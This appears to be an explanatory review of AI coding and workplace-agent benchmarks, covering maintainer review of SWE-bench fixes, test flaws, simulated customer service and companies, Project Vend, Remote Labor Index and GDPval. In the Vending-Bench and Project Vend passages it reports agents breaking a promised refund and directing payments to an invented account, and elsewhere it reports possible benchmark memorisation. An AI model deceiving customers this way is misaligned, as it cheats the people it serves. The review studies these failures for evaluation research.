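If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. Adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests, compared with 35 points before adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI solutions passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%.

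The reference rate is uncertain because it is based on 47 solutions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. There is clearly a gap, but its size depends on how strict these maintainers would be with good human code.

For most rejections, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the solution did not work properly, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Combining these reasons with the problems found in the other two studies gives a fuller classification.

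| Reason for rejection | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty behaviour | The change does not fix the reported problem | Better tests, or a careful reading |
| Damage elsewhere | The fix breaks another part of the project | Tests of the whole project |
| Formatting | The code breaks the project's style rules | An automatic style checker |
| Missing tests or documentation | A new function has no usable description | The project's rules for contributors |
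| Poor fit with existing code | The change repeats a function the project already has | Familiarity with the code |
| Wrong choice for the project | A quick patch where a thorough repair was needed | Tacit project context |

Developers can turn some of these requirements into automatic checks and train models on them. This is much harder to do when the requirement is that new code fit the existing code, and harder still when the right choice depends on tacit context.

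Successive Claude models improved in different ways. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, so two models with similar test scores can leave a maintainer with different amounts of repair work.

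### The trend in maintainers' decisions

The study is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainer scores is growing. Adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

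METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% time horizons, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each issue would take a person.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

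The ratio between the two horizons ranges from 2 to about 20, with no clear trend over time. These fits appear to use the maintainers' decisions without the 68% adjustment, so part of the difference comes from reviewers who would also reject merged human code. SWE-bench also has little data near many of the horizons. METR firmly concludes only that horizons are much lower under maintainer review.

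All five models are now old. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, has entries up to 16 November 2026 but no repeat of the study with newer models.

### Disagreement between reviewers

Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human code that their own projects had merged, so one could argue that the gap mostly reflects arbitrary decisions by reviewers. The adjustment accounts for this if reviewers were equally strict with human and AI code. They may not have been, because they could have recognized some merged solutions or guessed from a solution's style that it came from an AI.

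The reviewers also rated how close each solution was to being mergeable. On average, they judged the human solutions to be 90% of the way there, so many of the rejections seem to have been over final details. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting a solution as a success if reviewers judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard, but the AI models' scores were still only around half of their test scores. Most of the gap therefore does not come from objections to nearly finished work.

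Familiarity with a project also makes reviewers more consistent. In METR's internal experiment, different maintainers' scores for the same submissions correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at 50% to 60%. Many submissions were clear failures, which people who know the code can easily agree on, so the maintainers' figure may overstate their agreement on borderline work.

Another stdlib-js task shows why outsiders can find code hard to review. The agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each element of a list and then returns the list, whereas the maintainers' version returns nothing. The agent's version also skips empty elements. The tests covered neither difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was right. A maintainer might have known at once or had to ask a colleague.

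In the 2026 study, the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. It may have helped them a lot, since all four passing submissions in the 2025 study lacked adequate tests.

### One attempt without revision

The human solutions in SWE-bench had usually been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, whereas the agents had one attempt and received no comments. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code, and expects that better prompts and other help could fix many of the remaining problems.

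A reviewer could point out some faults, such as missing documentation, in a short comment. But most submissions in the 2025 study had several faults, and someone has to find them all. A fair comparison would let agents respond to reviews until the maintainer accepted the change or gave up, and would record how long each side spent. None of the three METR studies did this. METR suggests that the need to fix faults in AI-written code may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its 2025 trial.

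An agent can fail to meet a requirement even when it is stated in advance. In the 2025 study, METR told the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to run any style checks the project provided, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had formatting or type errors. The agent may have ignored the instruction, failed to get the checks to work or misread the results. Newer models probably follow such instructions better.

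### Written project guides

Many projects now try to give agents the missing context in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The file typically explains how the code is organized, how to build and test it, and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. Research in 2025 mostly described what these files contained, and experiments in 2026 tested whether they help.

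*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written guides for such agents. The agents worked with no guide, the developers' guide, or one that the agent's own model had generated. Compared with no guide, developers' guides raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and generated guides lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, generated guides also had no significant effect on the success rate. Generated guides raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' guides raised them by up to 19%.

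The agents followed the guides. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a guide, they also ran more tests and read more files. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting guides to specific instructions, such as unusual conventions, that are not already in the project's general documentation.

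However, a guide had little room to raise the success rate in this experiment. Many of the original issues were too vague to use, so the researchers had an AI agent write detailed descriptions based partly on the real solution, and they used tests to score the resulting code. A guide to the project's preferred design or documentation style could have left that score unchanged even if it made a maintainer much more willing to accept the code.

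In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two newer agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on real pull requests from three projects. The agents worked with no guide, with the full guide in every prompt, or with a set of files on different topics to consult when needed.

| Agent | No guide | Full guide | Files to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
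| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences was significant, but with so few tasks, the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The experiment makes a very large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

Khatri also looked at attempts that failed only a few tests, and attributes these failures to poor engineering rather than missing knowledge. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. The distinction between poor engineering and missing knowledge isn't always sharp, because a project's guide could state a preference for one of these approaches.

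Written context did seem to save time in one project, where running every test took more than 20 minutes. With the guide, which included a warning about this, Claude Code ran the full set of tests 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by about 23%. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance. It is consistent with Lulla and colleagues (2026), who, according to Khatri, found that guides reduced agents' running time and output.

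Both experiments that measured success rates judged the code with automatic tests, so they don't show whether guides make the code more acceptable to maintainers. Answering that would require maintainers to review solutions written with and without a guide, not knowing which were which. A guide can also only help with context that someone has written down.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

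Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, a diagram-drawing tool had to show the types declared in a program. The tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the description. One of these problems came from a pull request that fixed three faults. The description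 mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. It represents 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, had estimated 5% to 10%.

Memorization may explain how GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a setting called edit_only, which a later version of the software introduced. The tests required this setting, but the problem description did not specify it.

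Overly strict tests could make METR's gap look too large, because its main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 issues, and they found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample was small and not random. Even if maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failed solutions, roughly the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the adjusted gap would still be about 12 points.

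OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The company estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some have tests that reject valid solutions, while others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers most often chose letting incomplete solutions pass as the fault for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

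The best models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The model may have benefited from weak tests, guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the original solution. Kaddour and colleagues' study of agents' confidence also used SWE-bench Pro, so some of the fixes it counted as wrong may have been right.

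OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after this audit. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Both existing benchmarks reuse issues and tests that developers wrote while working together, often after long discussions that the models do not see.

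## Simulated workplaces and small real businesses

Code review brings another person into the work only after the agent has finished. In a simulated workplace, the agent has to deal with customers or colleagues while it works. Researchers build such a workplace from three parts:

- a workspace of company documents, databases and software, which the agent can read and partly change;
- other people, usually played by language models that follow private instructions;
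- a check on the final state of the workspace, which ignores what the agent claims to have done.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a simple final check from AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate phones. A text message counts as sent only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database.

### A customer-service task step by step

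Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), simulated customer service at an online shop, with 115 tasks, and at an airline, with 50. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for looking up or changing records. Only the simulated user, who plays the customer, sees the customer's instructions. One of the shop tasks goes like this:

1. A customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.
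2. The agent finds her order and checks the policy, which allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. It can therefore do only one of the two things she wants.
3. The agent works out that returning the bottle would save her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64. Mei wants to hear both amounts.
4. Mei prefers the larger saving. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the tool that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.
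5. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

An agent fails if it exchanges the bed and chair as soon as Mei mentions them, because the order then no longer allows a return. The check covers the result but not every rule about how to reach it, so an agent can pass even if it returns the bottle without asking Mei for the confirmation the policy requires.

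Although Mei's conversation is open-ended, her task has only one possible final state. Yao and colleagues ensured this by running each draft task with an agent and rewriting the customer's instructions until no other final state was possible. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it excludes customers who have not decided what they want.

### Success on every one of several trials

An agent can handle Mei's request correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next, because the wording of both sides varies. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* trials of the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded trials, the estimate is

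pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with six successes in eight trials, the average success rate is 75%. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those trials, 15 contain only successes, so the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 21%.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the shop tasks, but it succeeded in all eight trials on only about 25% of the tasks. These scores are out of date, but they imply that GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of them. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, the eight-trial figure would also have been 61%.

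Reliability matters more here than in programming. A coding agent with good tests can try five times and keep the attempt that passes, but a customer-service agent changes a real order on its first attempt.

Later versions make the conversation harder. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the user and the agent can operate tools in these tasks, as when a support worker talks a customer through a repair. τ-trait, described in *CAST* (2026), gives simulated users varied personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks.

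### Simulated users compared with people

These scores depend on whether a language model behaves like a customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more similar to one another. They tended to give all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and changed course after the agent's mistakes without objecting. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

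On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The effect on success rates was smaller. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its success rate with people. The average difference was about 10 to 22 percentage points for the simulators in their main table, and about 8 between separate groups of people. A good simulator may therefore talk quite unlike a customer and still produce nearly the right success rate. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators.

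*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in four countries, found that simulators made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately hard ones. Replacing one simulator with another changed success rates by up to 9 points. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Simulated users may still be good enough for comparing assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which they ranked assistants much as people did, though only for math tutoring and document writing. Estimating how much worse agents do with real customers requires an accurate absolute success rate, and an error of 10 points is large for that purpose.

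Even the human comparison probably understates the problem, because the participants were paid crowd workers who followed the same written instructions as the simulators and had no order or refund of their own at stake. The ratings they gave the conversations afterwards had little to do with whether the agent passed τ-bench's check, so the score, like the simulation, misses part of what customers care about.

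### Simulated companies

TheAgentCompany, released in 2024, places the agent in a software company with internal websites, code, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. In one task, the agent has to persuade a colleague to reduce a request. The benchmark has 175 tasks, and the best agent in its 2025 version finished about 30% of them without help. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in that test.

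Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested agents as support staff at Corecraft, a fictional computer parts retailer with its own customers, employees, orders and support tickets. The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. Several other models searched for graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", got no results because the name was "VortexLabs" in the database, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name.

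The stronger models failed more often on inferences that a person would make easily. One customer asked for a refund because his son had used his card, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 read the message but didn't classify it as a return. All the authors work at Surge AI, which sells data and environments for training models, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models still need them. That interest could have influenced the choice of tasks and the 40% figure, though the examples don't depend on it.

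### A company built before its tasks

Corecraft's designers created its records to support the tasks. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) tested what difference this makes by rebuilding a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated and anonymized records, including material unrelated to any task. The agent takes an employee's position on a given date and sees what that employee could have seen, which for some positions is 775 files. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history. As benchmark designers usually do, both experts also picked the files they thought an agent would need for each task, typically about nine.

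Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every task with the experts' files and with everything the employee could see. The results are the shares of the 72 grading criteria that the models met, not the shares of tasks they completed.

| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
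| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records viewed per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The 8.7-point drop in the pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points. The drop seems to come entirely from failures to find evidence, since the extra files did no harm once the agent had read the right ones. Having an expert pick the files in advance also hid part of the difference between models, reducing Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 points to 7.7.

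Switching from one expert's files to the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian compare this with the 19.8-point gap between the best and worst agents, and ask benchmark designers to report how they chose their materials. But the 6.6-point average ignores the direction of each change, so chance alone would produce a positive figure. Each task has only about 54 scores per expert, and if those scores were independent, chance would account for about 6.5 points. They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, every task showed a difference of at least 1.2 points, including the three of eight for which the experts picked identical files, so at least part of the effect is noise. The 8.7-point drop doesn't have this problem, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

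Given everything the employee could see, Opus 5 passed 79.5% of the criteria, Grok 4.6 passed 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 59.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with TheAgentCompany's 30% because they count individual criteria rather than whole tasks, and each task has nine criteria on average. If criteria passed independently, Opus 5 would meet all nine only 13% of the time. Failures probably cluster in some tasks, so the true share is likely higher, but a manager who needs documents ready to sign would still have to correct many of them.

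WorkWorlds covers eight tasks at one company. The workplace doesn't change during a run, and all the evidence is in files or records. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to find written context, and tacit project context would add to that difficulty.

### Organizational difficulty as a separate dimension

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue that such experiments measure something other than the technical difficulty of a task. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker has the goal, the information needed and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when the worker has to get these from other people or activities. In their example, a human resources employee has to work out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer depends on a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits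 administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential.

They divide organizational conditions into six dimensions: dependence on other activities, the distribution of information, authority, timing, conflicting incentives, and changing circumstances. METR's messiness factors cover some of the same ground, including real-time coordination and changing environments, but none concerns who has the authority to decide.

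Barres and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 522 prominent benchmarks from their published descriptions. Only 118, or 23%, claimed to include any of the six dimensions, and only four included knowledge held by colleagues. Benchmarks built from commissioned projects can lack all six, because the agent works alone with the materials supplied. Coverage rose from one of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026, though part of this rise reflects which benchmarks the industry's indices track.

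Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, and Barres was the lead author of τ²-bench, a link they disclose. Mercor would sell more if the field took their advice, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

The count shows what benchmarks leave out, but not that agents are bad at it or that organizational skill develops separately from technical skill. If the two skills always rose together, a separate dimension would be a useful label for designers but wouldn't help forecasters much. Testing this requires keeping the technical task fixed while changing the organization around it. τ²-bench does so by comparing an agent that makes a repair alone with one that has to guide the user through it, and success drops substantially in the second case. This result shows the drop at one date, but not whether it shrinks as models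 improve.

### Agents as teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same approach to 18 current models. The benchmark gives each model 240 tasks in three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works in a team where nothing goes wrong. In the third, which is the test version, a teammate causes trouble by speaking scripted lines, and the model's replies determine which line comes next. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model solves the solo version.

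The table gives the average scores of five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at their default settings.

| Problem in the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100% |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96% |
| A teammate has the decisive fact but does not see that it matters | 88% |
| A senior teammate is absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83% |
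| The agent inherits work in which a weaker model has cheated | 81% |
| Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73% |
| An upset teammate with a key fact withdraws | 45% |
| A teammate presses for its own division of resources | 16% |

Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best overall score, 82.2%. The five leading models scored only about 3 points lower when working in a calm team, and a further 25 points lower when a teammate caused trouble. Real teams don't have this trouble all the time, so the average loss at work should be smaller than these scores suggest.

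In one of the tasks about unowned work, the agent buys supplies for a university. A supplier announces that prices will rise 9% on Monday, the day an £18,640 order is due to be placed by a colleague who is on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In a study of an earlier set of models, three commercial models handled this kind of unowned work in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy days, when they had their own work and routine messages kept arriving. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much ordinary clutter reduces an agent's performance, and 20 points is a large drop for tasks that the models can do when they have nothing else to handle.

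The low score for handling conflict exaggerates how badly the models did. Under pressure, the leading models reached the best possible deal in 14% of runs, but their deals were worth 95% of the maximum on average. One of the 13 pairs of people whose recorded negotiations supplied some of the tasks reached the best deal, though each person was bargaining for themselves. Extra reasoning raised the overall scores of most of the six models tested with it, but it made all six worse at handling conflict because they gave in more readily. Progress in general ability may therefore not improve every kind of teamwork.

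Models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, which somewhat supports treating teamwork as a separate dimension. However, general capability still explained much of the variation, so the two overlap considerably.

### Realistic sources and easier tasks

Wu and colleagues built 94 of their tasks from real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. The tasks from real records were easier by an average of 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.4). This contradicts the assumption that more realistic tasks are harder, which is part of the basis for METR's messiness score, where a real-life source adds a point.

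The sources also differed in subject. Accident reports produced the easiest tasks, and negotiations and team decisions produced the hardest. Benchmark items may have been kept because they were difficult for models, whereas accident reports were included because something went wrong for people. Wu and colleagues turned every record into a short conversation with an outcome that code can check, which probably removed much of the original mess. The result shows that basing a task on a real record doesn't by itself make it hard for an agent, but it is weaker evidence about unedited real work.

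The models ranked in almost the same order on both kinds of task. Tasks built for a benchmark may therefore be about as useful as real records for choosing between models, even if they are misleading about absolute performance.

### Businesses that run for months

In most simulated workplaces, nothing changes until the agent acts, and a single task ends within hours. Vending-Bench 2, published in 2025 by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Barres and colleagues note that the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but no colleagues, managers or approvals. They classify it as covering timing, conflicting incentives and changing circumstances, but not authority, the distribution of information or dependence on other activities.

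The score is the money in the bank at the end, so no one has to define a correct answer for each decision. From a starting balance of $500, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Scoring by profit can also reward conduct an owner would not want. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. The instruction to make money didn't include keeping promises to customers, and the score could not reflect the broken promise.

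Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose products, set prices and dealt with customers at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

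In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better records of customers and costs, and a second agent acted as chief executive. Shops also opened in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, than to the chief executive, which approved most requests for lenient treatment. Models, tools and procedures all changed between the phases, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

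Customers could still talk the agent into bad decisions. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a version of it in their newsroom to give away most of its inventory. Many of these customers were manipulating the agent for fun, which made them harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers. The simulated users in τ-bench, by contrast, are easier to deal with than real customers because they cooperate more.

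## Professional and freelance work judged by people

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 rely on human judges because a program can check a bank balance or a shop's database but can't reliably tell whether a client would pay for a floor plan. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents whole freelance projects and asked judges whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent did as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models tasks written by experienced professionals and asked other professionals whether they preferred the model's work or the expert's. The best model equalled or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

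### Freelance projects and a client's standard

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mainly from work that freelancers had already done. They began with Upwork's 64 categories and ruled out 21 that they could not test fairly. These included physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as raising a website's search ranking), and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser (such as server programming). Freelancers then sold them samples of past projects for $41 on average. After review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the median project price was $200.

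Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the agent receives a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements. It must produce a floor plan with dimensions, alternative furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The freelancers presumably sold samples they were proud of, which makes the standard harder to reach.

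Three evaluators judge each project, and the reported agreement between them is 94.4%. This is weak evidence about how well they agree on borderline work. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's own leaderboard, gives the scores below. The last column converts them into numbers of projects.

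| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

An earlier score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5 was provisional because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when access to the model became restricted. If the other 22 had all failed, the score would have been 14.6%. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for the 16.1% score would run from about 12% to 21%. As of 23 July 2026, the leaderboard listed no model newer than Fable 5.

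Better models are only one reason for the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more generous setup for the three newest models, with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The budget rose from $30 per project at launch to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. The published scores don't include an older model in the new setup, so readers can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the models.

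The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on four earlier models. It was far too lenient on the newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models correctly. Such a judge can miss flaws like the one in the floor plan project, where GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

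The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had taken, so METR's formula, in which success falls with length, fits these projects poorly. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the agents still can't, while they finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. With so few successes per model, a modest effect of length could go unnoticed. But the result suggests that a single time horizon would be a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

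### Expert tasks and blind comparison

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and within them chose the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Human graders compared results on a public set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The median task in this set takes an expert five hours. The paper gives the mean as about seven hours in its text and 9.5 hours in a table.

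The occupations in *GDPval* include lawyers and registered nurses, but the tasks cover only what these people do at a computer, so a high score for nursing is not evidence of skill in caring for patients. In one task, shown on a conference poster about the benchmark, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to taking reservations. One attached file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, so the remaining work is mostly to combine them into a clear, well-designed document.

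The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's author. They saw the request, the files and unlabelled results, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's results sometimes included its name. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time, which means many choices between good deliverables were close or a matter of taste.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the paper's best score, with 47.6% wins or ties, and did especially well on appearance. GPT-5 was more accurate but often lost because of its formatting. OpenAI designed this test and sells models, but it reported that a competitor's model came first, which is some reassurance about bias.

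Scores on GDPval have since risen well past parity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, no longer include GDPval. They show that Astra scored 50.0% on the company's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, has introduced AA-Briefcase, a test based on complex projects. Fable 5 led it with a rubric score of 56%. Some professional work is therefore still hard for current models, but GDPval may no longer contain much of it.

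### The same model at 6% and 85%

GPT-5.5 scored 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index and 84.9% on GDPval, so differences between models can't explain the gap between the benchmarks. Task length probably doesn't explain it either. Freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks, but agents did no worse on the longer projects.

Complete instructions make GDPval easier. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and a reviewer from the same occupation had confirmed that a colleague could do each task with the context supplied. Patwardhan and colleagues tested shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled to work out the missing context. But the Remote Labor Index has fairly complete briefs too. Freelancers supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers asked them for anything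 missing. Differences in instructions therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

Graders also answer different questions on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but a client's standard isn't necessarily harder to meet than an expert's preference. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's on GDPval. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and in 23% of cases the new rater preferred GPT-5's version. GPT-5 had lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 82% were usable, if those that won or tied were usable too. GPT-5 would therefore have scored higher on GDPval if graders had judged only whether its work was acceptable, and the gap between the two benchmarks would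 have been wider. The Remote Labor Index requires more than acceptable work, because the result must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did. But GPT-5 passed only 1.67% of the freelance projects, and the different question seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The freelance projects also differ from GDPval in the work itself. They include animation, architecture, audio and 3D design, and often require several linked files. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. GDPval includes some audio, video and design files, but its median task requires a single file. When Scale Labs classified the failures on freelance projects, 45.6% involved amateurish work, 35.7% involved incomplete deliverables, such as videos that stopped early, and 17.6% involved technical problems, such as corrupt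 files. A project could have more than one of these faults. The early successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which AI tools already did well.

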